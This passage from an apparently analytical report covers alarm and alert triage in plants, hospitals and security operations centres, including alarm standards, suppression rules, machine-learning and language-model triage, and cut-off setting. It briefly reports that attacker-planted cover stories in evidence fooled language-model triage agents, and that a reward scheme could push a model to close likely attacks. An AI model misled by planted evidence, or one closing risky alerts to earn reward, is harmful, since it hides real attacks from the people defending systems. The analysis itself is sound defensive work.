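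*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first experiment. Thirty-nine volunteers each ran ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator, five with alarms listed by time and five with alarms grouped by priority. Alarms arrived at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in ten minutes. The researchers measured how quickly the volunteers acknowledged an alarm and began to correct the problem, and whether they responded correctly.

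The student participants performed about equally well at every rate from 1 to 10, but much worse at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority improved performance at 20 by about 40 per cent. Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015), in an article with the same title, recommended a limit of one alarm a minute, which is ten times EEMUA's goal for normal operation.

The students worked for only ten minutes at a time, and a third of their alarms were high priority, far more than in a well-designed plant. A second experiment therefore tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers in hour-long sessions with the recommended mix of priorities. Chemical Processing reports that these professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm when 15 alarms arrived in ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At the higher rate, a queue began to build up. They kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending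 less time on the low-priority ones.

An operator who spends 26 seconds on each alarm needs 13 minutes to handle 30, so a queue forms when 30 arrive in ten minutes. At that pace, the operator could handle about 23 in ten minutes, which fits Strobhar's suggestion in Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* that 20 to 25 may be workable. But this would leave no time to run the plant, talk to colleagues or keep records. Even 15 alarms at 19 seconds each take up nearly half of an operator's time. The targets look conservative if an operator only answers alarms, but more reasonable once these other duties are counted.

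Cutting the rate from ten alarms in ten minutes to one did not make the students respond better. If the other nine alarms were useful, hiding them would remove information without speeding up responses. But the experiments tested overload, and an hour on a simulator is too short to show whether people gradually discount alarms that are usually false, so removing false alarms may be worthwhile even when the alarm rate is low.

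A plant can also meet an alarm rate target by hiding alarms, because the target covers only alarms that sound. An operator who shelves 30 noisy alarms lowers the average alarm rate immediately, even if nobody repairs the equipment. Managers who see the rate fall therefore need to check how many alarms are hidden.

### Rules with legal force

Neither alarm standard is law in itself, but regulators can use them when assessing alarm systems. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the European version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice, so British inspectors can judge alarm systems against it.

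American pipeline companies have binding rules on alarms. In 2005, the National Transportation Safety Board published a study of 13 accidents on hazardous-liquid pipelines. Computerised control systems had played some role in ten of them, according to *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies*. Harvey and colleagues recount that Congress passed a bill the next year calling for standards for reviewing and auditing alarms. Hart Energy's *Managing SCADA Alarms* describes the rule that the pipeline regulator then proposed.

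The final rules, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas pipelines and 49 CFR 195.446 for hazardous liquids, require a company to identify, at least once each calendar month, safety-related points in its control system that have inhibited alarms. The same check covers points that have produced false alarms, which people may soon be tempted to inhibit as well.

A company can meet the monthly check requirement by checking on 1 June and 31 July, but an alarm that someone inhibited on 2 June could then go unnoticed for almost 60 days.

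The rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires a way for the crew to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert, such as a horn, if a fault in the alerting system causes the alert and it interferes with flying. The control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could use it by accident or out of habit. As soon as the crew suppresses an alert, the cockpit must show clearly and unmistakably that it has been suppressed.

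The habit clause addresses the behaviour that Lloyd's Register saw on ships, where engineers routinely silenced alarms without acknowledging them. On-screen notices and regular log reviews suit different jobs. A pilot may need the missing alert within minutes, before any office could review a log. A pipeline company has thousands of points and several shifts of controllers, so a notice on one screen could easily get lost, and a regular review by someone else is more useful. A control room could reasonably have both.

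The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses guidelines to review control-room designs. Brown, O'Hara and Higgins (2000) updated the guidelines on alarms in *Advanced Alarm Systems*. They concluded that research supported processing alarms to reduce their number, but stressed that operators need access to the suppressed ones. They also said that operators need information on how reliable an alarm is and a way to confirm that it is valid. An operator who can call up a suppressed "low flow" alarm can check whether the software's explanation for it is right.

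Security operations have no widely adopted equivalent of these standards. The IEC standard covers alarms from a security system only if they reach a plant operator through the control system, and it excludes the design and management of the security system. Vendors and customers therefore make their own rules. Microsoft's Sentinel exceptions expire after 24 hours by default, which resembles the time limit on shelving. But Microsoft's rule that moves data-loss alerts out of the Defender queue took effect unless customers switched it off. In a plant that follows the standards, someone responsible for the site would have to approve such a change first. Hiding an alert from the entire system, as an option in Microsoft's endpoint product does, would also conflict with the nuclear guidance on access.

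### What changes with a learned filter

The plant standards allow for more than simple fixed rules. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) lists adaptive and predictive alarming among the advanced methods covered in another ISA technical report. ISA has also set up a working group on digital methods whose scope could include artificial intelligence. But the standards' controls on suppression assume that each decision to hide an alarm has a stated reason, was reviewed in advance, and changes only with approval. A filter that learns from past alerts can violate all three assumptions.

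In the hot-water system, the rule hides the high-temperature alarm when the water is supposed to be heating up or cooling down. A model trained on a year of operators' responses might learn that they ignore this alarm at around two in the morning, when the system usually sanitises itself. The model and the rule would give the same result on most nights. If a steam valve stuck open at two o'clock on a night with no sanitising, the rule would let the alarm sound, but the model might hide it. An engineer would reject the time of night as a reason to ignore overheating, but nobody wrote that reason down for an engineer to review.

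Advance review is also much harder. The table for the hot-water system has 12 entries, and a careful reader can check every one. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible input combinations, even if each input is only yes or no. Reviewers can test a sample, but they could miss a gap like the one in the cooling step.

Change control relies on comparing the system with approved values, as when a technician checks that a setpoint is still the approved 95°C. But retraining a model can alter how it treats thousands of alarms without changing any setpoint. A site could freeze the model and run a stored set of past alarms through each new version before approving it. Engineers would then review every alarm that the old version showed and the new version hides. This tests only the situations in the stored set, and a plant's archive may contain no example of the rare fault that an alarm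 is meant to catch.

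## How do triage systems decide what to hide or relabel?

### Conditioning the signal

The simplest methods work on readings from a single sensor, before any software interprets the alarm. They deal with chattering alarms, which sound and clear repeatedly, and fleeting alarms, which clear almost as soon as they sound. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, lists deadbands, delays and filters as the main remedies.

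Suppose a tank's high-level alarm has a setpoint of 80 per cent, and the level hovers around it. Eight readings, taken ten seconds apart, might be:

79.6, 80.2, 79.8, 80.3, 79.7, 80.1, 79.9, 80.4

The level rises past the 80% alarm limit four times in just over a minute, so the operator gets four alarms. With a deadband of one percentage point, the alarm stays active until the level drops below 79%, so the operator gets only one. With an on-delay of 20 seconds, the alarm sounds only if the level stays above 80% for that long. The level drops back sooner each time, so no alarm sounds.

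Both settings can hide a real problem. If the level settles at 79.5 for an hour and then climbs towards an overflow, no new alarm sounds, because the deadband kept the old one from clearing. The on-delay leaves the operator 20 seconds less to respond to every genuine alarm. That hardly matters for a tank with half an hour to spare, but it would for a vessel that bursts in 30 seconds.

An engineer can explain any result from the setting and a graph of the level. But when an on-delay prevents an alarm, the system never raises it, so it won't appear in a list of suppressed alarms.

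The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes signal validation, which compares sensors that measure the same quantity or related ones and discards readings that look false. This removes alarms caused by a broken sensor, but it fails when several sensors break in the same way. For example, if two of three level sensors stick at 60 per cent, a majority vote rejects the one that works.

### Fixed logic

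Other rules depend on what the rest of the plant is doing. The first two columns of this table follow the Commission's list of approaches, and the third gives one way each could fail.

| Basis of the rule | What it hides | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Alarms that are normal in the current mode, such as low pressure during start-up | The plant is not in the mode the software has on record |
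| A higher limit already passed | The "high" alarm once the level passes the "high-high" limit | The level falls back between the limits, but the "high" alarm does not return |
| A known state | Alarms that go with a well-defined situation, such as a pump trip | Another fault sets off one of the same alarms |
| Cause and effect | The alarm for an effect when its cause has an alarm of its own | The effect has a second cause |
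| Relative significance | Alarms for minor disturbances during a major one | A minor disturbance gets worse or hinders the response |

Hiding a "high" alarm when the "high-high" alarm is active loses the least information, because a level above "high-high" is also above "high". Hiding an alarm because another event explains it is riskier. A pump trip explains low flow, but a pipe could also have burst, and the flow would be low either way. The operator might discover the burst only after restarting the pump.

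Rules based on mode or state work only if the software has the right information. At Milford Haven, a valve was shut but its reading said "open". A suppression rule that relied on that reading would have applied the wrong logic, and the operator would have had no reason to doubt it.

The Commission also describes logic that creates an alarm when an expected event does not happen, such as when some control rods are not fully inserted within a set time after an emergency shutdown. This logic is useful alongside suppression. If a pump trips and the "low flow" alarm never becomes active, the pump may still be running or the flow sensor may be broken. A rule that only hides "low flow" would not reveal the problem, because the operator sees the same screen whether or not the alarm occurred.

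Fixed logic can remove many alarms. In the Commission's simulator, rules for nuisance alarms cut the number by about half, and adding rules for redundant alarms raised the reduction to about three-quarters. The reason for each decision is also easy to find if the system records which rule hid which alarm.

### Adding up risk

An attack on a company network often leaves several traces that are each too weak to justify an alert. Risk accumulation adds up this evidence for each person, account or device (an "entity") and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), documentation for the security product Splunk reports large reductions in alerts from this method, but few peer-reviewed studies have evaluated commercial versions.

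Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested one version on a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Each entity has a risk r between 0 and 1, and each new signal with a weight w raises it:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

If r and w were independent probabilities that the old and new evidence came from an attack, the result would be the probability that at least one piece of evidence did. But the numbers are used only to rank entities, and Canale warns against reading them as probabilities.

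The weight depends on the signal's own score, s, and on f, the number of times a day that its rule fires:

w = s / (1 + log(1 + f))

With the natural logarithm, a signal that scores 0.6 has a weight of 0.6 if its rule never normally fires, and about 0.11 if the rule fires 100 times a day. The system alerts when an entity's risk reaches 0.7, but only if two different signals agree or one weighs at least 0.5. Two signals of weight 0.6 raise an entity's risk from zero to 0.84, while eleven signals of weight 0.11 are needed to pass 0.7.

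This discount resembles what people do when they learn that an alert is usually false, but the formula measures only how often a rule fires, not how often it is right. A rule that fires on 100 infected laptops loses as much weight as one that fires on 100 harmless updates. In Canale's simulation, 300 new harmless programs a day made the "first-seen program" signal so common that the system found only 5 per cent of the attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70 per cent.

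An account's risk also halves every six hours. Suppose a signal raises the risk to 0.6. If another signal of weight 0.4 follows at once, the risk rises to 0.76 and the system alerts. If the second signal arrives six hours later, the risk has dropped to 0.3 and rises only to 0.58, so an attacker who works slowly can stay below the threshold. A slower decay would catch more of these attacks, but it would also let unrelated harmless events add up.

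An analyst can recalculate an alert's score if the system stores every signal with its time and weight. But the record for one laptop is not enough, because a signal may have had a low weight only because the same rule kept firing on other machines.

### Learning from past decisions

Many security filters learn from analysts' past decisions, as Ndichu and colleagues found in their survey. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes such a system at Sophos, whose analysts monitor many customers' networks.

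When an alert arrives, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated similar ones over the past day, week and month. It does this for alerts of the same category, both at that customer and across all customers, and for alerts involving the same users or machines. It also checks how long ago that category last appeared. A model made of many small decision trees uses these figures to estimate how likely an analyst is to investigate the alert, as a score from 0 to 1. The system closes alerts that score below a cut-off and ranks the rest by score.

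A triage system that uses analysts' past decisions as inputs can react within minutes, without retraining. If analysts start investigating alerts about one user account, the next alert about that account scores higher.

Turcotte and colleagues also show analysts the score and the inputs that influenced it most. For example, an analyst might see that other analysts investigated most similar alerts at the same customer. This explains the score, but not why those analysts made their decisions or whether they were right.

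The same approach can fail more seriously in a hospital. In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) used 6,453 prescriptions that had set off warnings at a Taiwanese teaching hospital to train models that predict whether a doctor will accept a warning. The models' inputs included the drug, the diagnosis and the doctor's identity. When a model predicts a rejection, they suggest withholding the warning or showing it without interrupting the doctor. A doctor who dismisses every warning could then receive fewer of them than a careful colleague who writes the same prescription. The proposal includes a weekly email to each doctor about the alerts, but the patient may have taken the drug by the time it arrives. Even high accuracy would not show that withholding these warnings is safe, because the study measured whether the models' predictions matched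 the doctors' responses, not whether those responses were safe.

Triage models learn from labels, which are records of past decisions. The more familiar of two problems with labels is that models copy the mistakes in them. During its first six months of live use, AACT missed two security incidents entirely, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Customers usually report such errors before the next retraining, but the live system uses recent labels immediately, including those that nobody has corrected yet.

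Labels can also come from an older filter. In *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022), the training data came partly from analysts' comments on existing filter rules. If an analyst had commented that a rule removed benign activity, every signal the rule had caught could count as a false positive. Suppose the furniture seller's exception for "drop table" alarms was too broad and caught some real attacks. A model trained this way would learn to treat those attacks as harmless, and might go on dismissing similar ones after someone had corrected the rule.

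The other problem is that people don't label the alerts the model closes, so its closures can reinforce an earlier mistake. Suppose a category produces 100 alerts a month, five of them real. In March the analysts are in a hurry and close all 100 as benign. In April the model closes the next 100 by itself. If the software records those closures as benign too, the category's history shows 200 benign alerts out of 200, which makes the model even more likely to close the alerts in May.

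Sophos does not train AACT on alerts that the system itself closed, so the model cannot reinforce its own mistakes. AACT had closed about 729,000 of the roughly 1.2 million alerts in the six-month dataset, which left 474,000 for training. Excluding the closed alerts does not correct those mistakes, because nobody has reviewed the real alerts among them. AACT therefore also sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category.

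A triage system can also leave an alert unscored. Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with DeepCASE, an earlier system that groups similar sequences of alerts for analysts to label. DeepCASE closes a new sequence if it matches a harmless group, and leaves it unscored if no group matches closely enough. On data from simulated attacks, it left an average of 8,558 out of 127,152 alerts unscored, and about three-quarters of those belonged to attacks. A filter that treated unfamiliar alerts as probably harmless would have closed most of those attack alerts.

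### Asking a language model

Unlike a classifier, which works from a fixed list of inputs, an agent built on a language model can choose what to look up. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which each agent starts from a single alert and searches a live security database for evidence.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides triage among several agents. Suppose one account logs in from two distant cities. The first agent decides which kind of investigation the alert needs. Another retrieves the login records and checks whether the cities are more than 500 miles apart and whether anyone could have travelled between them in the time between logins. A final agent combines the findings into a report with a verdict. The system marks the alert "actionable" if any line of investigation finds cause for concern. The median alert took about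 two and a half minutes to process.

An alert that isn't judged actionable goes into one of four "non-actionable" categories, including "undetermined", for alerts with insufficient evidence. A missing record can therefore get an alert classed as non-actionable, just as an innocent explanation can. An attacker who deletes the login history, or a fault that stops the system from collecting it, could leave an alert undetermined. It would be safer to send undetermined alerts to a person.

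In Canale's version, the model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the user's job and normal working hours. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. "Needs review" is a separate verdict. The basic design closes an alert if the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more. A stricter design requires a confidence of at least 0.9 and an accumulated risk below 0.9.

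The model writes the confidence figure as part of its answer rather than measuring it. The figure is well calibrated if, for example, nine-tenths of the verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right, but nothing guarantees this. Canale trained small models on examples that all carried a confidence of 0.9, and the models then stated 0.9 on every answer, so a cut-off of 0.9 blocked nothing. The separate limit on risk still worked because it did not depend on the model's self-assessment. Canale suggests instead calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to each verdict, checked against alerts with known answers, but did not test this.

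A well-calibrated model can still miss attacks when they are rare. If a model receives 1,000 alerts, including ten attacks, and calls them all benign with a confidence of 0.99, it is right 990 times. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it closes all ten attacks. A confidence cut-off can separate attacks from harmless alerts only if the model's confidence is lower for attacks.

Training can introduce a cut-off that nobody chose deliberately. Canale also trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1. Sending an alert for review earned nothing if it was harmless and half a point if it was an attack. For an alert with a probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are:

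- **Closing:** (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- **Review:** 0.5p

Closing an alert gets a higher reward whenever p, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4, so a model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a one-in-three chance of being an attack. After this training, the model wrongly closed more attacks of unfamiliar types in all six runs. Canale thinks the reward may explain this but could not test it directly, because the models' stated confidence never varied.

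A language model's report does not prove which records decided its verdict, even though it can look like the fullest explanation of all. In Canale's tests, no answer cited an event missing from the evidence, so an analyst could at least check the records. Running the model again may not help, since Google's Gemini 4 could give a different answer to the same alert even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The attacker may also have written some of the evidence. One cover story that fooled models in these tests was a program description claiming that engineers had authorised an urgent repair.

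### When the label changes

Several of these methods depend on a running history, such as accumulated risk or the share of similar alerts that analysts investigated. If that history is stored under a label, changing the label can erase the history.

Suppose three signals about one account arrive within a few minutes, each with a weight of 0.4. The risk rises from 0.4 to 0.64 to 0.78, and the system alerts at the third signal. If the system instead keeps a separate risk for each type of threat, and relabels the case from "unusual login" to "data theft" after the second signal, the risk for the new label starts at zero and the third signal raises it only to 0.4. If the label changed after every second signal, the risk would never exceed 0.64, however many signals arrived. A similar loss of history affected the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

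AACT may also treat an alert as a new category if a supplier renames it, because it identifies categories by the detector and rule that produced the alert, or by the alert's title. It gives a category with no history a past investigation rate of zero, the same rate as a category whose alerts analysts have always closed. AACT also uses the history of the users and machines involved and the time since the category last appeared, which reduces the damage. Turcotte and colleagues mention a better solution, which is to start from an assumed rate. For example, the system could act as if analysts had investigated one of ten earlier alerts, and let real decisions gradually outweigh that assumption.

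Evidence can also split when the system treats one person as two entities. Canale found that this happened with a person's device and account when no inventory linked devices to their owners. Two signals of weight 0.5 give a combined risk of 0.75, which is enough for an alert. If the signals are split, each entity has a risk of only 0.5, and the analyst sees neither.

A safer design attaches the history to the account, machine or object and keeps it when the label changes. Sophos also stores every label an alert has had, so an analyst can see that a "benign" alert was once "malicious". Old evidence can stop being relevant, for instance when a laptop passes to a new employee, so the system needs a way to retire it for a stated reason. A change of label alone is a poor reason to retire evidence, because if an alert's label keeps changing, the software has failed to settle on one and a person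 may need to examine the alert.

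## Where should the cut-off be set when a person reviews what is left?

Triage systems such as Sophos's AACT close alerts according to a numerical cut-off that someone has to choose. A strict filter passes an alert to a person only if the evidence is strong, so it saves more work but closes more real alerts than a lenient one.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Engineers developed signal detection theory for electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to human judgement. The theory distinguishes between a detector's sensitivity and its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the detector separates real problems from harmless events, and the criterion is how much evidence is required before it raises an alarm.

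Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the trade-off with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified version, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some patients and alarm some healthy people. Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more patients but also alarms more healthy people. Only a better test, with less overlap between the two groups, can reduce both errors at once.

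The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between the average reading for real problems and the average for harmless events. At a d′ of zero, the readings don't help tell the two apart. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real problems a detector catches against the share of harmless events that set it off, for every possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves the detector along its curve, while a more sensitive detector has a higher curve.

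The best point on the curve depends on prevalence and on what each error costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the detector should raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio > (false share ÷ real share) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the problem is real than if it is not. The cut-off for this ratio should be higher when problems are rare and lower when missing one has serious consequences.

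### Ten thousand alerts a day

Suppose a security team receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. A filter closes 95 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the real ones. About 509 alerts remain, of which 9.5 on average are real. The share of real alerts rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent, and the filter closes one real alert every two days on average. At a minute per alert, daily review time falls from 167 hours to eight and a half.

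Even after this filter, 98 per cent of the alerts in the queue are false. Ndichu and colleagues link this problem to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. For half of the alerts in the queue to be real, the filter could pass only about one false alert in a thousand.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives a formula for the share of items that a first stage passes on:

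share passed = prevalence × share of real items passed + (1 − prevalence) × share of false items passed

In the example this is 0.00095 + 0.04995, or 5.09 per cent, and nearly all of it is false alerts. Most of the fabric images that the first stage passed on were also false alerts. It passed on 53 per cent of the images, and 85 per cent of those showed no defect. If defects fell from 8 per cent of images to 1 per cent, the first stage would still pass on half.

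Real filters can be much weaker than the one in the example. *Tri-Reader* (2026) describes software that screens possible lung tumours on scans. To keep 95 per cent of the cancers (397 of 417), the software had to let through 72 per cent of all candidates, including 63 per cent of the harmless ones. A filter with those rates would leave the security team about 6,300 alerts a day instead of 509.

### How well must the person do afterwards?

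An alert now has to get through two stages. The filter must pass it, and the person must then recognise it as real. The share of real alerts that the pair catches is therefore

(share of real alerts passed) × (share the person catches after filtering)

Filtering raises total detection only if this product is greater than the share the person caught without the filter. If the analysts caught 60 per cent of real alerts unaided and the filter passes 95 per cent of them, the analysts have to catch more than 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or just over 63 per cent, of the real alerts they receive. If the filter passes only 60 per cent, they need to catch every one to match their unaided result.

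The table shows the same filter at five settings, assuming that the scores of real and false alerts follow bell curves of equal width whose means are about 3.3 standard deviations apart (d′ ≈ 3.3).

| Real alerts passed | Alerts left per day | Real share of the queue | Detection needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,685 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 95% | 509 | 1.9% | 63% |
| 90% | 232 | 3.9% | 67% |
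| 80% | 80 | 10% | 75% |
| 60% | 18 | 33% | 100% |

With each step down the table, the queue looks better to the analysts, but the break-even condition becomes harder to meet. The losses in the bottom row are realistic, since all five standard agent designs tested in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* missed at least 40 per cent of attack-related alerts.

Whether the analysts can reach the required rate depends on why they were missing attacks before. If they judged alerts perfectly but had time to read only 6,000 of the 10,000, they could read all of a 509-alert queue, and total detection would rise from 60 to 95 per cent. If they read every alert but missed 40 per cent of the attacks because those looked harmless, a shorter queue might not help at all.

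Making real problems more common in the queue can also improve detection. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory search task in which people missed 30 per cent of targets when prevalence was 1 per cent, 16 per cent when it was 10 per cent and 7 per cent when it was 50 per cent. At those rates, a filter that raised prevalence from 1 to 10 per cent would raise detection of the targets it passed from 70 to 84 per cent. If it passed 83 per cent of all targets, people would find as many as they would without it.

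Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among specialists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, keeping prevalence at about 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, they missed 12 per cent. On these figures, a filter that raised prevalence from 1 to 50 per cent would have to pass about 80 per cent of the cancers for radiologists to find as many as they would without it. But the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

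The example's filter raises prevalence only to 1.9 per cent, so real alerts remain rare and the analysts may gain little from this effect. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's crews performed about the same after the Commission's software removed three-quarters of their alarms, but they had already handled every disturbance well without it. A buyer should therefore measure detection after filtering rather than assume it will rise.

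*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) measured how many relevant items a first stage misses in a different task, sorting scientific articles for medical reviews. A language model did both stages. It found 81 per cent of the relevant articles when it screened abstracts before reading full texts, and 89 per cent when it went straight to the full texts. Skipping the abstracts raised the cost of converting documents to text from about $37 to $303 and let in more irrelevant articles.

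### The best setting for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor and its operator as two detectors that receive noisy, partly overlapping information. Designers usually choose the criterion that gives the monitor alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that the monitor and operator together can perform much better if the criterion is adjusted to the operator's workload.

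If the filter acted alone, each alert it passed might cut an employee's laptop off from the network. When an analyst reviews the alerts first, a false one leads only to an unnecessary review, so the filter can be more lenient. But the analyst has limited time, and a filter that is too lenient can use it up.

For example, suppose the analysts can read 509 alerts a day, take them in random order and recognise 90 per cent of the real ones they read. When the filter passes 95 per cent of real alerts, they read the whole queue and catch 86 per cent of the day's attacks. When it passes 99 per cent, they read less than a third of the queue and catch only 27 per cent. If illness cuts their capacity to 250 alerts a day, the best setting in the table becomes the one that passes 90 per cent of real alerts. They then catch 81 per cent of the attacks, compared with 42 per cent if the filter stays at 95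 per cent.

Ranking the queue by score avoids most of this loss, because analysts who run out of time leave the least suspicious alerts unread. In effect, the cut-off then depends on how much time they have. The unread alerts remain on the list, so a colleague with time can continue from where they stopped.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, summarise Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person working with an alert may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, however, student pilots detected conflicts more accurately, and flew better at the same time, with a lenient alert that gave about four false alarms for every miss. But roughly half the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course. In a stream where one alert in a thousand is real, a lenient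 setting produces far more false alarms for each real one.

The pilots could also check the traffic display when the alert was silent. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most a person can gain in such an arrangement. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1 and receive independent information, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. A filter that hides alerts allows even less gain, because the person cannot correct it when it wrongly closes an alert.

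### When is it worth closing an alert?

Let p be the chance that an alert is real, r the chance that a review would catch it if so, M the cost of a miss and c the cost of a review. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × M. Reviewing it costs c, plus p × (1 − r) × M for the real problems that the reviewer misses. Closing is cheaper when

p × r × M < c

If a review costs $10 and catches 60 per cent of real alerts, and a miss costs $50,000, the team should close alerts with less than a 1-in-3,000 chance of being real. This rule leaves out the harm a reviewer does by acting on a false alert. Counting that harm would favour closing slightly more alerts.

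The cut-off should depend on the chance that an alert right at the cut-off is real. This is higher than the average for closed alerts, because the alerts just below the cut-off are the most suspicious ones the filter closes. In the example, the filter closes 9,491 alerts a day, including half a real alert on average, so the average chance is about 1 in 19,000. With the bell curves assumed earlier, an alert exactly at the 95 per cent setting has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real. Reviewing that alert is worth $30 and costs $10, so the filter closes too many alerts.

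Applying the rule exactly would pass about 97.6 per cent of real alerts and leave analysts 960 alerts a day to review. The 450 extra reviews would cost $4,500 and prevent an average of $7,800 in losses, as long as the analysts' detection rate did not drop under the heavier load.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It assumes that the analyst catches every attack they see, and it counts the cost of review only for false alarms. The cut-off is then the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

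A ratio of ten to one, which gives a cut-off of 9 per cent, is less cautious than it sounds. In a stream with 999 false alerts for every real one, it puts the filter in the bottom row of the table, where it passes about 60 per cent of real alerts and leaves 18 alerts a day to review. The dollar figures above imply a ratio of 5,000 to one.

Few teams know the cost of a missed attack that precisely. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) tested how much this matters on simulated oil wells. The software estimated whether a strange sensor reading came from wear, weather or an attack, then chose the action with the lowest expected cost. In the basic version, a missed attack cost 60 units, while an analyst's review cost 3 and resolved 95 per cent of attacks.

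They then tried 144 combinations, with a missed attack costing from 20 to 600 units and reviews resolving between half and all of the attacks. Policies that could send doubtful cases to an analyst had the lowest cost in 134 combinations, although sometimes only slightly. This supports keeping human review as an option when costs are uncertain. It does not settle the cut-off, because a thirtyfold change in the cost of a missed attack also changes the cut-off thirtyfold.

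The policy with the lowest loss was usually to wait six hours after the alarm, by which time the software correctly identified 73 per cent of attacks, up from 42 per cent. But Aljumaily and colleagues counted no loss from the delay itself. They calculated that deciding at once is better if an attack does more than about half a unit of damage an hour, which is less than a hundredth of the loss from missing it.

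A team can also compare workload and misses directly, without assigning a value to either. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* models two ways of replacing one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. One cuts the workload by 44 per cent and misses one cancer that routine screening found, while the other cuts it by 37 per cent and misses none. A hospital can debate whether reducing the workload by a further seven percentage points justifies missing that cancer.

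The smaller the share of real alerts that reviewers catch, the more alerts the system should close. If they catch only 6 per cent instead of 60, the cut-off rises from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300. That is correct while the reviews stay poor, since they find so little. But training the reviewers or giving them better evidence may be a better use of the money than closing more alerts.

### Why one cut-off does not suit every alert

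Costs and detection rates vary between types of alert, so the closing rule gives each type its own cut-off. In this invented example, each review costs $10:

| Type of alert | Cost of a miss | Share a review catches | Close if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk email | $1,000 | 90% | 1 in 90 |
| Unexpected administrator account | $500,000 | 60% | 1 in 30,000 |

A single cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would send analysts junk email whose review is worth about $1 and close administrator alerts whose review is worth almost $300.

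Two alerts with the same score can also have very different chances of being real, and a cut-off based only on the strength of the evidence would treat them identically. Suppose a model finds that the evidence in each alert is ten times more likely if there is an attack than if there is not. If one in a thousand alerts of the first type is real, the evidence raises the chance that the first alert is real to only 1 per cent, whereas if one in five of the second type is real, the chance for the second alert rises to 71 per cent.

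Actual differences can be even larger. Among the 1,247 alerts in the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, none of the 433 alerts about successful email logins were part of an attack, while all 187 alerts from a rule for web-server errors were. An administrator might want to close every login alert and escalate every web-server error alert.

That would be risky elsewhere, because the sample covers a single attack scenario over four days, and an attacker with a stolen password also produces a successful login. Even if future logins resembled the sample, 433 harmless cases in a row would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.7 per cent are real attacks. To show that the rate is below 1 in 3,000, a team would need around 9,000 harmless cases in a row.

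### When the assumptions fail

The break-even condition holds whether or not the filter and the person make the same mistakes, but a forecast of the person's detection rate after filtering often assumes that their mistakes are independent. Suppose an analyst would catch 60 of 100 real alerts without the filter, and the filter closes five of the 100. If the errors are independent, the analyst catches 57 of the remaining 95. The total stays at 60 if the filter closes only alerts that the analyst would have missed, and falls to 55 if it closes only alerts that the analyst would have caught.

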